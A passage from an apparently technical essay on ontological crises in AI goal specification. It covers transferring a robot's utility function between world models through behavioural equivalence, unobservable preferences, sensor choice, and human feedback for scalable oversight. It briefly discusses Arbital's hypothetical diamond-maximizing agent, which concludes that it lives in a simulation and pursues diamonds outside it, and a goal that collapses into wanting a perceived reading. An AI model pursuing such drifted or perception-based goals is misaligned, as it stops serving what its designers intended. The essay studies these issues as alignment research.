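| 5 (right end) | [1 − c³, 1] | [0.875, 1] | [0.271, 1] |

With c = 0.5, the robot should go to the right end, which agrees with the maps de Blanc reported. With c = 0.9, the intervals overlap, and a utility function that satisfies all the inequalities can give the right end 0.271 and its neighbor 0.81. The right end is guaranteed to be best only if 1 − c³ is greater than c, which requires c to be below about 0.68.

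The two models don't determine c. If c is close to 1, any difference in behavior counts almost fully, and we learn very little from the bounds. If c is close to 0, only the current reading matters. The answer is then definite, but the robot's goal has in effect become to see the reading "right end", which is a goal about perceptions, the kind de Blanc wanted to avoid.

The ranges also depend on L. Suppose the robot's goal was to stand in old cell 3. That cell is at distance c = 0.5 from old cell 2, so L must be at least 2. If utilities must stay between 0 and 1, new cell 4 has a utility in [0.5, 1], but the middle cell's utility could be anywhere in [0, 1].

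Kosoy faces a similar choice when extending a reward from one model to all instrumental states. One option is the extension that changes as slowly as possible, which is usually not unique. Another is the extension with the shortest computer program. Kosoy leaves the choice open.

### A lamp behind a wall

Suppose a lamp sits behind the corridor wall, where the robot can neither see nor affect it. A state consists of the robot's cell and the lamp's setting, such as (4, on), and the designers prefer the lamp to be on. Let σ be the map that switches the lamp's setting and leaves the cell unchanged. It preserves every reading and commutes with every move, so it is a homomorphism from the model to itself. Then !_X ∘ σ is also a homomorphism into P, and by uniqueness it equals !_X. The states (4, on) and (4, off) therefore have the same image in P, so every utility function on P assigns them the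 same utility.

This preference doesn't affect what the robot should do, but it would if the robot had a button that toggled the unseen lamp. The same proof would apply, because toggling also commutes with σ.

Random maps don't help. With the lamp, no map φ from the new model to the old one can meet de Blanc's requirements that it depend only on structure and be an isomorphism between isomorphic models. Switching the settings in the new model leaves its structure unchanged, so φ would have to treat "on" and "off" alike, whereas an isomorphism must keep them apart. A map that respects the symmetry in both models gives each setting probability 1/2, and the preference disappears. (A similar symmetry argument ruled out a natural map from sets of options to probabilities.)

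One can reply that a preference about something unobservable is not worth keeping. Hirsh reports that at the 2021 summit Myers described a view he called covariant realism, in which what is real is whatever stays the same across equivalent models. On this view, the difference between "on" and "off" is not real. Kosoy compares valuing something wholly unobservable to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing. A donor in Dominica who pays to prevent malaria in Africa cares about something observable, because someone could check whether the people there are alive.

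Kosoy's example of a bodyguard robot is harder to dismiss. The robot may have to block a bullet with its own body, after which it observes nothing. If every state after its destruction gives the same empty observations, a reward based on behavior can't distinguish states where the person survives from states where the person dies. Kosoy suggests allowing arbitrary rewards for these states, and relying on an outside adviser because the robot can't learn from its own destruction.

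We can also keep the preference by making utility an output of the system. States with different utilities are then never equivalent, so every utility function passes through the final coalgebra. Feys and colleagues treat decision processes this way. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* explains that they also obtain long-term discounted value by coinduction, using Banach's theorem that a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point. The rewards therefore determine the long-term values. But a new model has this type only once each of its states has a reward, and the agent was trying to find those rewards. In the new model, we could assign utility 1 to either setting of the lamp and get a valid coalgebra.

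### Who chooses what counts as behavior

The map into P is unique only after someone has chosen the type of system, including what the robot can observe. To see how much this choice matters, we keep the two corridors and the old utility function and change only the sensor. With L = 1 and c = 0.5, the bounds for the last two cells are as follows.

| Sensor reading | New cell 4 | New cell 5 (right end) |
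|---|---|---|
| left end, right end or neither | [0, 0.25] | [0.875, 1] |
| number of the cell, counted from the left | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] |
| both | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

With the counting sensor, new cell 4 looks like the old goal cell until the robot moves right and reads 5 instead of 4. In this case, the goal resembles "stand in the fourth cell" more than "stand at the end". With both sensors, neither new cell 4 nor new cell 5 gives a reading that the old goal cell gave, so the bounds no longer help.

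In the lamp example, the designers could give the robot more sensors, such as a camera behind the wall to distinguish "on" from "off". Richer observations let the designers express more goals on P, but they leave fewer new states with a close match in the old model. The designers would also have to know in advance which distinctions they care about.

New distinctions can raise questions of value that never arose under the old goal. The article *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, an AI safety site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started, describes a hypothetical agent built to make as much diamond as possible. When the agent discovers neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, a question that can remain open even if we know every relevant fact about the chimpanzee's brain.

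Even an exact match between the old and new models may not determine what the agent should value. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith. She might still want to help the poor, but for a new reason, and she might give up other goals. If her old and new views predicted the same experiences, as they could, the theorem would carry over all of her goals that depend only on behavior, even though some of her reasons had gone.

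### Keeping the internal structure of a model

The final coalgebra leaves out how a model produces its behavior, and some of that information can help identify a goal. Suppose both models contain an electricity meter that is connected to the lamp and counts up only while the lamp is on. The robot can't see the meter, so the two settings are still behaviorally equivalent. But relabeling states can no longer exchange "on" and "off", and a map that respects the parts and their connections can distinguish them. The compositional theories of Myers and others represent such parts explicitly. If nothing in the model responds to the lamp, however, the symmetry between "on" and "off" remains.

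Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) uses internal structure to state a goal before the agent has learned its model. In a small example, the goal refers to the environment variable that the agent does not observe, and the agent searches its learned model for a variable that fits this description. Hibbard proves that the agent then has no reason to manipulate its observations. He also points out that a description may match nothing in the learned model. A goal about John Smith's health, for instance, requires the agent to recognize both John Smith and health.

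Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models in which people can find the valued objects, such as diamonds. People can look for the cause of a picture of a diamond in a causal network, but not in an arbitrary program that predicts the picture. This approach seems more promising than comparing behavior alone, but it depends on the parts of the old and new models corresponding. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that models at different levels of detail may not correspond and may even contradict each other, and that a better model may not contain the valued objects.

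### Keeping the old ontology

An agent might avoid the crisis by continuing to evaluate everything in its original terms. Arbital's article describes an agent that wants to maximize diamond and considers only universes made of classical atoms. After seeing the results of quantum experiments, it would conclude that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing a huge computer that simulates quantum physics and controls its webcam. It would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation. Its utility function stays well defined but no longer refers to the diamonds its designers had in mind.

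Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) questions whether utility should depend on complete descriptions of the world in the first place. In the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent assigns utilities to events it can think about, such as "there is a chair in the room". If A and B cannot both happen, the utilities must satisfy

U(A or B) = (P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

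Chairs and quarks have equal standing here, so a discovery in physics doesn't force the agent to redefine a goal about chairs. According to a review published with the essay, the problem is real but the essay contains only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change the utilities of those events.

The review prefers a theory that keeps utility functions. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, lets each hypothesis have its own kind of physical states. The hypotheses share a set of computations, and a construction called the bridge transform determines which of these the physical universe runs. A goal about computations therefore keeps its meaning when the hypothesis about physics changes. The theory restricts which preferences an agent can have, and designers would still have to express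 what they value as a goal about computations.

### Asking people again

A commenter on Arbital's article thinks the difficulty comes only from writing the goal directly into the agent's model, since an agent that has learned what "programmer" means from experience can use the same method to find programmers under a new physical theory. *Constituting What Counts*, a 2026 paper that draws on phenomenology, also moves away from the search for one right ontology and focuses on how to build a meeting point between a person's picture of the world and an AI system's.

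Human feedback can provide information that behavior does not. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a person's values by a weight for each of several features. A linear map Λ turns the weights into the true value of each course of events. Another linear map E turns them into the person's feedback, which depends on the features the person believes to be present. If the weights can take any values, the feedback determines the true values exactly when Λ = Z ∘ E for some linear map Z. Equivalently, any change in the weights that leaves all the feedback the same must also leave all the true values the same. This condition resembles U = V ∘ !_X, with feedback in place of behavior.

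Suppose the features are "robot at the right end" and "lamp on", and the person giving feedback can see the robot but not the lamp. If the person never considers the lamp and treats the second feature as absent, the feedback reveals nothing about its weight. If the person instead thinks the lamp is on with probability 1/2 and gives numerical scores, the score for any position other than the right end is half the lamp's weight. The scores therefore reveal the preference for "on", even though no map based on the robot's observations could transfer that preference. Comparisons between positions would not reveal it, because the lamp contributes the same amount to each.

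To use this weight in a new model, someone has to know which of the model's states have the lamp on. Lang and Forré first assume that the features are known, then show that a different set of features can be enough. The new set must have a linear translation into the person's own features that agrees with the person's beliefs about each observation, and feedback must determine the true values in the new set too. They suggest looking for such features inside large AI models, but leave testing whether this works in practice to future work.
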